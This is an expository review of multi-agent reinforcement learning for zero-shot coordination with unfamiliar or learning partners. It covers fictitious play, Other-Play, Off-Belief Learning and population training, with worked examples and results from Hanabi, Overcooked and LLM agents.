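# Cooperating with Agents That Are Also Learning: Data, Computation and Robustness to Unfamiliar Partners

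## Cooperating with a partner who also learns

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. In cooperative settings, all the agents receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict and their only difficulty is coordinating. A designer who trains the whole team together can usually avoid this difficulty, but it returns when an agent has to work with a person or someone else's agent, whose strategy it neither controls nor knows in advance. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, or zero-shot coordination when the partners must cooperate from the first episode without having practiced together.

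A stationary partner follows the same strategy whatever our agent does. A learning partner, such as a person or another agent with a learning algorithm, changes its behaviour in response to what our agent has done. According to Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, most existing methods either assume a stationary partner or make very specific assumptions about how the partner learns.

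### A game with two right answers

Our agent, Alice, plays a game indefinitely with an unknown partner, Bob. In each round, both choose action 1 or action 2 at the same time. Both receive 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't.

This is a repeated matrix game. Each player has a finite set of actions, and a table G gives the payoff G(a, b) when Alice takes action a and Bob takes action b. The players repeat the game forever. Alice knows G but not Bob's strategy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each of his next actions after any history of play. Her score is her long-run average payoff per round.

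A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given partner strategy. If Bob always plays 1, Alice's best response is to always play 1. The game has two equally workable conventions, "both play 1" and "both play 2", and each succeeds only if both players follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going. Miscoordination is the reward that two competent agents lose when they follow different conventions.

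Self-play, the standard way of training game-playing agents, has this problem. An agent trains with copies of itself, and in the matching game it will settle on one of the two conventions, but the rules don't determine which. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

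Cross-play exposes the problem by pairing agents that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual calculation. A researcher trains agents with the same method S times, using a different random seed each time, and fills an S × S table with the score of every pairing. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large gap between them means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In the matching game, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is 1/2.

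### Two learners who never meet

The obvious remedy is to let the agents learn during play. Alice watches Bob, works out which action he favours, and plays that. The oldest rule of this sort is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. As *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) describes it, each player keeps a weight for each of the partner's actions, starting from arbitrary values. After every round, the player adds 1 to the weight of the action the partner just took. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a forecast of the partner's next action, and the player takes the best response to that forecast. In the matching game, this means playing the action with the larger weight.

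Let Alice start with weights (1, 1.5) on Bob's two actions, and let Bob start with (1.5, 1) on hers.

| Round | Alice's weights on Bob's actions | Alice plays | Bob's weights on Alice's actions | Bob plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | 2 | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1.5) | 1 | (1.5, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 2.5) | 2 | (2.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 2.5) | 1 | (2.5, 3) | 2 | 0 |

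Every two rounds each weight grows by exactly 1, so the differences between the weights return to where they began and the pattern repeats forever. The two weights always differ by a half, so no tie breaks the cycle. Alice's forecast approaches fifty-fifty, which is exactly how often Bob takes each action, but she still earns nothing. Fudenberg and Kreps use a similar example, in which the two players prefer different conventions, to object to the habit of calling such a process convergent, because the forecasts settle at an equilibrium while both players earn zero round after round.

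Now suppose Alice stops learning and commits to one action. If she always plays 1, she and Bob match from the first round on, because Bob's starting weights already favour 1. If she always plays 2, they fail to match in the first round, Bob's weights become (1.5, 2), and he plays 2 from the second round on. The next table compares these cases with those in which Bob is stationary, using the same starting weights throughout.

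| | Bob always plays one action | Bob uses fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always plays one action | They match in every round or in none, by luck | They match from round 2 at the latest |
| Alice uses fictitious play | They match from round 2 at the latest | They never match |

A learning partner can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what Alice does. Being stubborn is risky if Bob is stationary but safe if he is learning, while using her own learning rule is safe if Bob is stationary but risky if he is learning.

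Fudenberg and Kreps give a second example in which a player gains by committing to an action, this time in a game whose players have different payoffs. One of the row player's two actions is better for her whatever her partner does. If she takes it every round, a partner who uses fictitious play settles on the reply that gives her a payoff of 2. If she takes the other action every round, he eventually changes his reply and she gets 3. His payoff also rises, from 1 to 2.

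This endless mismatch depends on the exact payoffs. Sela and Herreiner (1997) proved in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that two fictitious players with full memory eventually coordinate in almost every two-action game of this type. The exceptions require a coincidence in the payoffs, which the matching game has because its two conventions have equal payoffs. If the shared payoff for matching on action 1 rises from 1 to 1.3, with the same starting weights as above, Alice and Bob match in round 3 and every round after.

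Sela and Herreiner also show that miscoordination can return when players remember only the most recent rounds, and that it can last forever over whole ranges of payoffs. In the simplest case, each player responds only to the other's last action, so a mismatched pair swaps actions every round, whatever the payoffs of the two conventions. However, Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, report that players coordinate with high probability over the long run if they forget old play and small random disturbances occur.

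The mistaken assumption behind these cycles is more general than any of them. Fudenberg and Kreps point out that fictitious play is what a Bayesian forecaster would do if convinced that the partner draws from the same unknown mixture of actions in every round. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that fictitious play eventually best-responds to any stationary strategy, but that miscoordination remains a general problem when two players both use it. When both players are learning, each is wrong to assume that the other is stationary. Fudenberg and Kreps reasonably ask why a player should imagine his rivals to be so different from himself.

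### Measuring what Alice lost

A common yardstick for a learner is external regret, the payoff lost against the best fixed action on the supposition that the partner's actions would have stayed the same. If Alice took actions a₁, a₂, … and Bob took b₁, b₂, …, her external regret over s rounds is

max over e of (1/s) × Σ [G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)],

where e ranges over the fixed actions and the sum runs over the rounds n = 1 to s.

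In the table of mismatches, over any even number of rounds, Bob plays 1 half the time and 2 half the time, so either fixed action would have matched half of his recorded moves. Alice matched none, so her external regret is 1/2 per round. But she could have earned a payoff of 1 in every round by playing 1 from the start, because Bob would then have kept playing 1. External regret misses half of her loss because it scores the alternative against Bob's recorded moves instead of the moves he would have made in response. Assuming that a partner's moves would have stayed the same is harmless if the partner is stationary, but if he is learning, it leaves out how he would have reacted, which is what Alice most needs to know.

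### From the matching game to larger tasks

The matching game consists of only two choices. Larger tasks, such as playing cards, cooking or driving, need a model with a changing state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is such a model for a single agent. Each action brings a reward and changes the state according to fixed probabilities. The agent's observations reveal only part of the state, so it must choose each action based on everything it has observed and done so far.

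A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, extends the POMDP to several agents that share a reward. Each agent has its own actions and observations, and the state changes according to the agents' combined actions. An agent's policy, or strategy, assigns a probability to each of its possible next actions based on its private history. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected total reward. The card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, which researchers use to test cooperation, are both Dec-POMDPs.

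If Bob's policy is fixed, even if it contains a learning rule, Alice faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes Bob's memory. But she does not know which POMDP she is in, so she has to assume something about Bob. Methods differ in what they assume.

### Three assumptions about Bob

One family of methods assumes that Bob plays near-optimally. Alice computes a joint strategy that is optimal for the pair and plays her half, trusting Bob to play his. This requires no observation of Bob. It fails when the task has several incompatible optimal solutions and Bob has chosen a different one, which happens half the time in the matching game if he is stationary. Work in this family therefore looks for solutions that independent designers would agree on. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known example, Other-Play, which changes the training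 objective so that agents cannot profit from an arbitrary choice between symmetric options. The simpler version, in which Alice plays her half of any optimal joint strategy, still does very well with the learning Bob of the example, because she keeps to her convention and he adopts it by the second round.

A second approach replaces the single guess about Bob with many. The designer produces a population of partners, either by simulation or by fitting models to recordings of real players, and then trains Alice to earn the highest average reward over partners drawn from it. Sriraman and colleagues write this objective as a best response to the population. Alice's network has a memory, so she can work out during the episode what sort of partner she has. Because she is trained to work with many partners, she may do worse with any one of them than an agent trained only with that partner.

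Population training has a subtler weakness when the partner also learns, as the matching game shows. Suppose the population consists of partners who always play 1 and partners who always play 2. Alice can open with either action and then copy Bob's action from the previous round, or she can open with either action and then play Bob's round 1 action in every later round. The two policies behave identically against this population and earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. But if Alice opens with action 2 against the Bob who uses fictitious play, she matches him from round 3 on by sticking to his first action and never matches him by copying his latest one. Sriraman and colleagues make the related criticism that an agent trained only with partners who hold fixed conventions learns only to follow, even when the partner would have followed it to something better.

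The Bayesian approach treats Bob's strategy as a hidden state that Alice infers. She starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy Bob might have, and updates it after each observation. She chooses actions by their expected consequences under the updated probabilities. Fictitious play is a special case in which the starting weights encode a prior over only stationary strategies and the player looks no further than the next round. If Alice planned further ahead and her prior also included the possibility that Bob uses fictitious play, she could discover that she can lead. Loftin and Oliehoek judge the Bayesian approach more general but less scalable than the others.

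Loftin and Oliehoek also see a deeper difficulty in writing down the prior. If Bob reasons in the same way as Alice, her prior has to allow for his actual beliefs about her strategy. Her strategy depends on her prior, so the prior must in effect contain a description of itself. They call this circular dependence hard to satisfy. Alice cannot avoid the problem by assuming nothing about Bob and simply learning, because their main theorem shows that no learner can cooperate reliably with every adaptive partner.

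### What each assumption costs

Loftin and Oliehoek claim that frameworks for learning to cooperate have to trade computational and sample efficiency against robustness to different partners. The idea is plausible. The more kinds of Bob a method allows for, the more it has to simulate, observe or reason about before it can act well. But they make the claim in passing, in their review of earlier work, and they measure nothing to support it. "Efficiency" also lumps together costs that can move in opposite directions, so a fair comparison needs four separate quantities:

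- partner data, meaning play with the real target partners or recordings of them;
- training computation, the processor time spent before Alice meets Bob;
- computation per decision, the work that Alice does each time she has to act;
- the reward lost with an unfamiliar partner.

The phrase "sample efficiency" causes the most confusion, because a sample can be either a simulated game or data from a partner. Simulated play uses electricity, and a designer can buy more of it. Partner data takes up the time of the actual people or agents with whom Alice will work, and sometimes none is available. Zero-shot coordination excludes partner data by definition. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) lists access to behavioural data among the things that learning rules for zero-shot coordination must do without. A method can thus use an enormous number of simulated games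 and no partner data.

Wolski and colleagues trained agents with Other-Play on a cooperative game called Yokai, and one training run took up to nine hours on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. They trained 176 policies, which took at most about 1,600 processor-hours in total and involved no play with outside partners. Methods also differ in how much computation they use per decision. A trained network needs one pass to choose an action, while an Alice who weighs many hypotheses about Bob and plans ahead under each may have to repeat that work at every move.

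Reward lost is the hardest of the four to define precisely, because it depends on who the unfamiliar partner is and on the baseline for comparison. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the difference between Alice's score with the partner she trained with and her score with a stranger. The gap to a best response is the difference between the most that anyone could have earned with that stranger and what Alice earned, which is a fairer standard when the stranger is bad at the game. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easy-to-measure proxy for the potential to coordinate with people. It is only a proxy because the strangers in a cross-play table all come from the same training method.

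The agents paired in cross-play usually come from the same code as well. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this inflates the scores by building 22 variants of one method and discarding the 11 that played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from the same variant scored 4.89 together on average and agents from different variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports using cross-play to test how well independently built agents cooperate, but the study covered only one game and one method, and every partner had trained for the same objective.

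## Assuming a near-optimal partner in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it as a benchmark with two tasks. One is to train a whole team to score as high as possible, and the other is to play with unknown partners after only a few games together. The first task has little room left for improvement. Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), averages 24.654 points out of 25 in the two-player game. Alice faces the second task, and her simplest approach is to assume that Bob plays near-optimally.

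Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the rules for two players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Alice and Bob hold five cards each and share eight hint tokens and three lives. Together they must build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

- plays a card, which succeeds if it is the next card its colour needs and otherwise costs a life;
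- discards a card, which regains a hint token;
- spends a hint token to name a colour or rank and point out every matching card in the partner's hand.

The score is the number of cards successfully played, but it falls to zero if the pair loses all three lives.

Hints are scarce, so good players make each one carry extra meaning. If Alice tells Bob that a card is green, he learns for certain that it is green, which Hu and colleagues call grounded information. If the two have also agreed to name a card's colour only when it is playable, he also learns that he can play it. The second inference is more useful, but it's valid only if both players follow the convention.

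Self-play agents invent conventions that outsiders are unlikely to guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play the second. Three such mistakes can end the game with a score of zero, so competent agents can do very badly together.

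### Relabelling the partner

Other-Play targets conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is a symmetry, and the five colours allow 5! = 120 such relabellings.

Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected total reward when Alice uses strategy π¹ and Bob uses π². Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

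E over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with equal probabilities, and φ(π²) is Bob's strategy with its labels changed accordingly. Suppose the pair used a red hint to mean "play your first card". Under most relabellings, Bob would attach that meaning to some other colour and the pair would lose points, so training steers them away from the convention. In practice, each agent sees the colours through its own random permutation in every training game, and the rest of the self-play algorithm stays the same.

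The lever game is a simple example of the effect. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn nothing unless they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine, but the game gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Two independently trained agents therefore match with probability 1/9, for an expected payoff of about 0.11.

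For Other-Play, the symmetries are the permutations of the nine equal levers, all of which leave the 0.9 lever where it is. Suppose both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability p. Relabelling spreads the rest of Bob's probability evenly over the other nine levers, so the objective is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This equals 1/9 when p = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, when p = 1. Every agent that maximises the objective pulls the 0.9 lever, so independently trained agents earn 0.9 when paired.

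That result depends on Bob having reasoned in the same way. Self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so an Other-Play Alice earns nothing with a self-play Bob, while a self-play Alice could expect 1/9. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that if one player uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better with a different learning rule. This gives designers a good reason to agree on Other-Play, but it doesn't help an agent whose partner's designer never agreed to it.

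In Hanabi, adding Other-Play's relabelling to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an auxiliary task instead, in which agents learn to predict which of their own cards are playable, raised it to 17.65. With both, agents scored 22.07 in cross-play and 24.06 in self-play, so relabelling accounted for only part of the improvement.

The same researchers ran a small test with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Games with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. These averages include points from games in which the players lost their last life, which the usual rules score as zero. That happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85%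 with the self-play agent.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-Play cannot remove a convention that treats every colour alike. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours leaves that rule unchanged. Most Other-Play agents signal that a card is playable by hinting its rank, but one of the 12 original runs used colour hints. When Hu and colleagues later deliberately built a colour-using agent and paired it with Other-Play agents, the average score was 4.05.

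*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a cleaner example. Two players each choose one of two levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Swapping the levers' labels changes neither rule, and both are optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches.

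The designer must also supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that discovering them is computationally hard. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* learns approximate ones by interacting with the environment, but its success depends heavily on the strategies it learns them from.

### Off-Belief Learning

Alice needs an assumption about Bob's strategy both to interpret his past actions and to predict his future ones. Self-play assumes the same strategy for both, so an arbitrary signal can sustain itself. For example, Alice uses a red hint to mean "play" because Bob will read it that way, and Bob reads it that way because Alice uses it to mean that. Off-Belief Learning breaks this circle by assuming one strategy for Bob's past actions and a different one for his future actions.

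1. Fix a starting strategy π₀, usually one that picks among the legal actions at random.
2. For any history h that Alice has observed, calculate how likely each hidden state would be if π₀ had chosen all the past actions. In Hanabi, the hidden state is mainly her own hand. A random player's choice of hint does not depend on which cards are useful, so Alice learns only the colour or rank that the hint reveals.
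3. Value each action a by its immediate reward plus the future reward if both players follow the new strategy π₁ from then on:

   Q(a | h) = E over s of [R(s, a) + V₁(s′)].

Here s is drawn from the beliefs in step 2, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and V₁ is the expected future reward under π₁.
4. Let π₁ choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). When the temperature T is small, π₁ nearly always picks the action with the highest value.
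5. Repeat with π₁ in place of π₀. The first pass gives level 1, the second gives level 2, and so on.

Hu and colleagues prove that each pair of π₀ and T leads to exactly one π₁ if the game has a maximum length and the players take turns. The proof works backwards from the last move, whose values have a single solution because they depend only on the rewards and the fixed beliefs. The values of each earlier move depend on those beliefs and on the later moves, which are already settled. Two designers who share only the method and carry out the calculation exactly will therefore produce compatible agents.

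A small signalling game shows why it matters that π₀ applies only to the past. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can signal with a light bulb without penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that he can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob gains 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can decline to guess for 0.5. They share all rewards.

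Self-play agents use the light to signal the pet. They score 10 points with partners who read it the same way and lose 10 with the rest, and the two cases are about equally common. At level 1 of Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing from it would then be worth 0 on average, so he declines and they score 0.5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the pet. She can count on him to name it, for a total of 5. A best response to a fully random partner would instead end the game for 1, because Bob's random action after she removed the barrier would recover less than 0.2 of those 5 points on average.

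Higher levels bring back conventions in a controlled way. At level 2, Alice interprets Bob's past actions as those of a level 1 player, who shares useful facts and avoids wasteful moves. If he passes up an apparently good action, she infers that he knows a reason not to take it.

Exact calculation is infeasible in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict a player's hand from the history, assuming that π₀ had chosen the past actions. During training, the program samples a hand from this network, simulates the next moves from the resulting position, and uses the outcome to train a second network to estimate the value of actions. They tested the agents with each other and with Clone Bot, a network that imitates the play in 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives their average two-player scores.

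| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 without any conventions, and it loses almost nothing when its partner comes from a different training run. Level 4 loses only 0.34 points in cross-play but more than 7 with Clone Bot, so an agent can work well with separately trained copies of itself and still fit poorly with human habits. From level 2 to level 4, the score with the colour-using agent rises from 18.74 to 21.78, but the score with a rank-using agent falls from 15.99 to 14.46.

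Off-Belief Learning has a unique solution in the lever game, but it also fails there, as *Expected Return Symmetries* points out. Suppose Alice pulls first and Bob pulls second without seeing her choice. If he believes that she chose at random, each lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 to him and the other is worth 0.09. At a low temperature he spreads his choice evenly over the nine better-paying levers, so whichever lever Alice pulls, her expected payoff is at most 1/9.

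### Simulation in place of partner data

Neither method trains on partner data, and Clone Bot's human games served only for testing. A designer who assumes that Bob is near-optimal can study the game by simulation alone instead of studying Bob.

Both methods require substantial simulation. Other-Play used two graphics processors to generate games, and its agents took less than 20 hours to reach 23 points in self-play. Off-Belief Learning ran 6,400 games in parallel on 40 processor cores. It used three graphics processors for the strategy network and one or two more for the hand-guessing network, and both networks needed further training for each new level. Neither paper gives the total number of training steps or the time per decision, though a trained network should need little time per decision.

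Solving the joint problem exactly can take far more computation. A deterministic strategy must specify an action for every sequence of observations an agent might have. With two possible observations per step and five decisions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences. If there are two actions to choose from, each agent has 2³¹ (about two billion) possible strategies, and two agents have 2⁶² possible pairs. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of sequences, which itself grows exponentially with the length of the task.

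Better algorithms can avoid checking every pair, but the problem remains hard in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that a Dec-POMDP of limited length with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) reports that the worst case may take doubly exponential time in practice, and that finding an exact optimum is undecidable when the task has no time limit.

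These limits apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and neural networks avoid them by approximating. But approximation weakens the guarantee of compatibility. Even in the cat-and-dog game, separate runs of Off-Belief Learning began to diverge at higher levels because small errors in rare situations grew from one level to the next.

### Results since 2025

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger stand-ins for human players. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Entrants to the challenge can train on only 1,858 of those games. The table shows average and median scores in games played with the stand-ins.

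| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | full dataset | 22.76 | 23 |
| Best response to an imitation of the full dataset | full dataset | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of the released games | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |

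Off-Belief Learning used no human data and came within two points of the stand-ins' own score. An agent that used 1,858 human games did worse than Off-Belief Learning, and one that used the full dataset did better, so these methods need an amount of data somewhere between the two to match it. The comparison favors the full-data agent because its partners learned from the same games. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, which suggests it usually played reasonably well but sometimes failed completely. An agent trained against a population of simulated partners averaged 14.01, about the same as Other-Play.

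These partners fit the assumption of near-optimal play unusually well. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, none scores below 13, and all follow a common family of conventions. This may be why Off-Belief Learning did so much better here than with Clone Bot, although the stand-ins' extra training also made them less likely to collapse in unfamiliar positions. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the stand-ins with real people.

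The specialised methods may be less necessary than they once seemed. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play but gave the agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. They report near-perfect cross-play between training runs in Hanabi, better than any earlier specialised method. They also prove that, for strategies stored as a table of probabilities, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy. But that strategy can be poor, as they found in a toy game and in the cooperative game Yokai.

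Large language models can play from a written description of the rules, without training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the cat-and-dog game and told them to aim for high scores with independently developed partners. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Each had reasoned that its convention was the usual one. GPT-5.2 chose the safe option of removing the barrier about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it chose that option about 5% of the time, although its copies did not reliably share a convention.

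Newer models don't consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players the same written principles for coordination helped, and they then consistently took the safe reward of 5. As with Other-Play, coordination improved when the designers agreed on a method beforehand.

### When the partner is learning

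In the matching game, Alice could safely stick to a fixed convention with a Bob who learns. The lever game also shows how much her choice of convention matters. Suppose they play 100 rounds and Bob uses fictitious play, starting with a weight of 1 on each of Alice's ten levers. He first pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1, because his expected payoff from them is slightly higher. If Alice pulled the 0.9 lever, its weight rises to 2 and his expected payoff from it becomes proportional to 1.8, compared with 1 for each of the others, so he pulls it from round 2 on. If she pulled one of the nine, he pulls that lever from round 2 on instead. The table gives Alice's expected total payoff.

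| | Alice always pulls the 0.9 lever | Alice always pulls one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Bob always pulls the 0.9 lever | 90 | 0 |
| Bob always pulls one of the nine, chosen at random | 0 | 11.1 |
| Bob uses fictitious play | 89.1 | 99.1 |

If Bob learns, the arbitrary choice that makes self-play agents fail in cross-play is harmless, and Other-Play's cautious choice earns 0.1 less in almost every round.

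If Bob keeps to a different convention, the mismatch can last as long as they play. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, and that Off-Belief Learning does not capture this. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) found in Hanabi experiments that agents built for zero-shot coordination struggle to adjust to new partners. A single early mismatch could also ruin every later round if Bob is a grim-trigger partner, who responds by never cooperating again.

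The assumption of near-optimal play also fits beginners poorly, even those who are trying to cooperate. In the cat-and-dog game, suppose Bob names the pet correctly with probability q after Alice removes the barrier. The expected payoff is −5 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 15, which beats the reward of 1 for ending the game only if q is above 0.8. If Alice assumes that q is 1, she will lose points while Bob is still learning to tell cats from dogs, but if she always ends the game, he never gets to practise.

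## Training against many simulated partners in Overcooked

People who are new to a task play far from optimally, and in ways that a self-play agent has never seen. Population methods prepare Alice for this by training her with a range of imperfect partners. Much of this work is tested in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, each cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Unlike in Hanabi, both can see everything except the other's intentions.

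Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that call for different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other unless they go in the same direction. Forced Coordination puts them in separate rooms. Only one cook can reach the pots, so the other has to pass onions and dishes across a counter. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around, but players may not notice. Asymmetric Advantages places each cook nearer to different equipment, and Cramped Room leaves them little space.

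### Average and worst-case reward

Wherever the partners come from, the training objective is usually the same. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, write it for a population of K partners with strategies π₁, …, π_K as

maximise over π: (1/K) × Σ J(π, πₖ),

where J is the expected total reward, as before. The worst-case alternative is

maximise over π: min over k of J(π, πₖ).

The two objectives can produce very different policies. Suppose nine of Alice's ten training partners only fill pots and the tenth only serves soup. If she always serves, she earns 100 with each of the nine and nothing with the tenth, because nobody fills the pots. If she first watches her partner and then takes whichever job is free, she loses some time and earns 85 with everyone. Always serving has the higher average, 90 against 85, so the usual objective produces an agent that earns nothing with one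 partner in ten. The worst-case objective selects the flexible policy. The average would too if more than 15% of the partners only served, so the result depends as much on the designer's choice of partners as on the training algorithm.

Worst-case training fails if one partner blocks the only pot for the whole episode. Every policy then has a minimum score of zero, so good and bad policies get the same value under the objective.

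### Partners copied from people

Carroll and colleagues built their simulated partners from recordings of human play. They recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, 76 in all, each about 1,200 steps long. They split each kitchen's recordings in half and used behaviour cloning to train a network on each half to predict the action a person took in each situation. One network was Alice's training partner, and the other stood in for a new person at test time.

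Because there was so little data, the researchers gave the imitations 64 hand-designed features describing the kitchen, and added a rule that made an imitation act at random if it had been stuck in one position for three steps. Alice then trained by reinforcement learning, first with copies of herself and gradually more with the imitation.

In simulation, self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in for a human player. The agent trained with an imitation of human play did better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in. The gap between these last two agents arises because the imitation and the stand-in are models of human play fitted to different recordings, so they differ slightly.

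Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner, which searched for near-optimal actions given a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but when it used the other imitation as its model, it got stuck in loops and could do far worse. The search also took so much computation that they could run it in only two of the five kitchens.

In the human test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the imitation-trained agent scored higher than both agents trained without human data, and it scored about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor imitations in those kitchens.

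Testing agents with learned models of human players can also give misleading results. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the play of such models with that of real players in three kitchens and found that the models did not reproduce some human behavior. An agent that fails only when its partner behaves in those ways will score better with the models than it would with people.

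### Partners from self-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained Alice without human recordings, using a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play.

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random seed, and save copies as they learn. Keep three copies of each: the untrained agent, the one that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent.
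2. Freeze these 96 partners, so that they learn nothing more, and train Alice with one drawn at random in each episode.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions and the saved copies different levels of skill.

Fictitious Co-Play requires no partner data but a lot of computation. Each agent trained for a billion steps on one graphics processor, which took three to eight days. Counting Alice, that makes 33 agents, 33 billion steps and at least 99 processor-days. Strouse and colleagues also trained an agent for a billion steps with a partner that imitated people, so Fictitious Co-Play used 32 billion extra steps to replace 25 human recordings. Those recordings amount to about 100 minutes of play at the speed of the later human tests, and Strouse and colleagues used half of the data only for evaluation.

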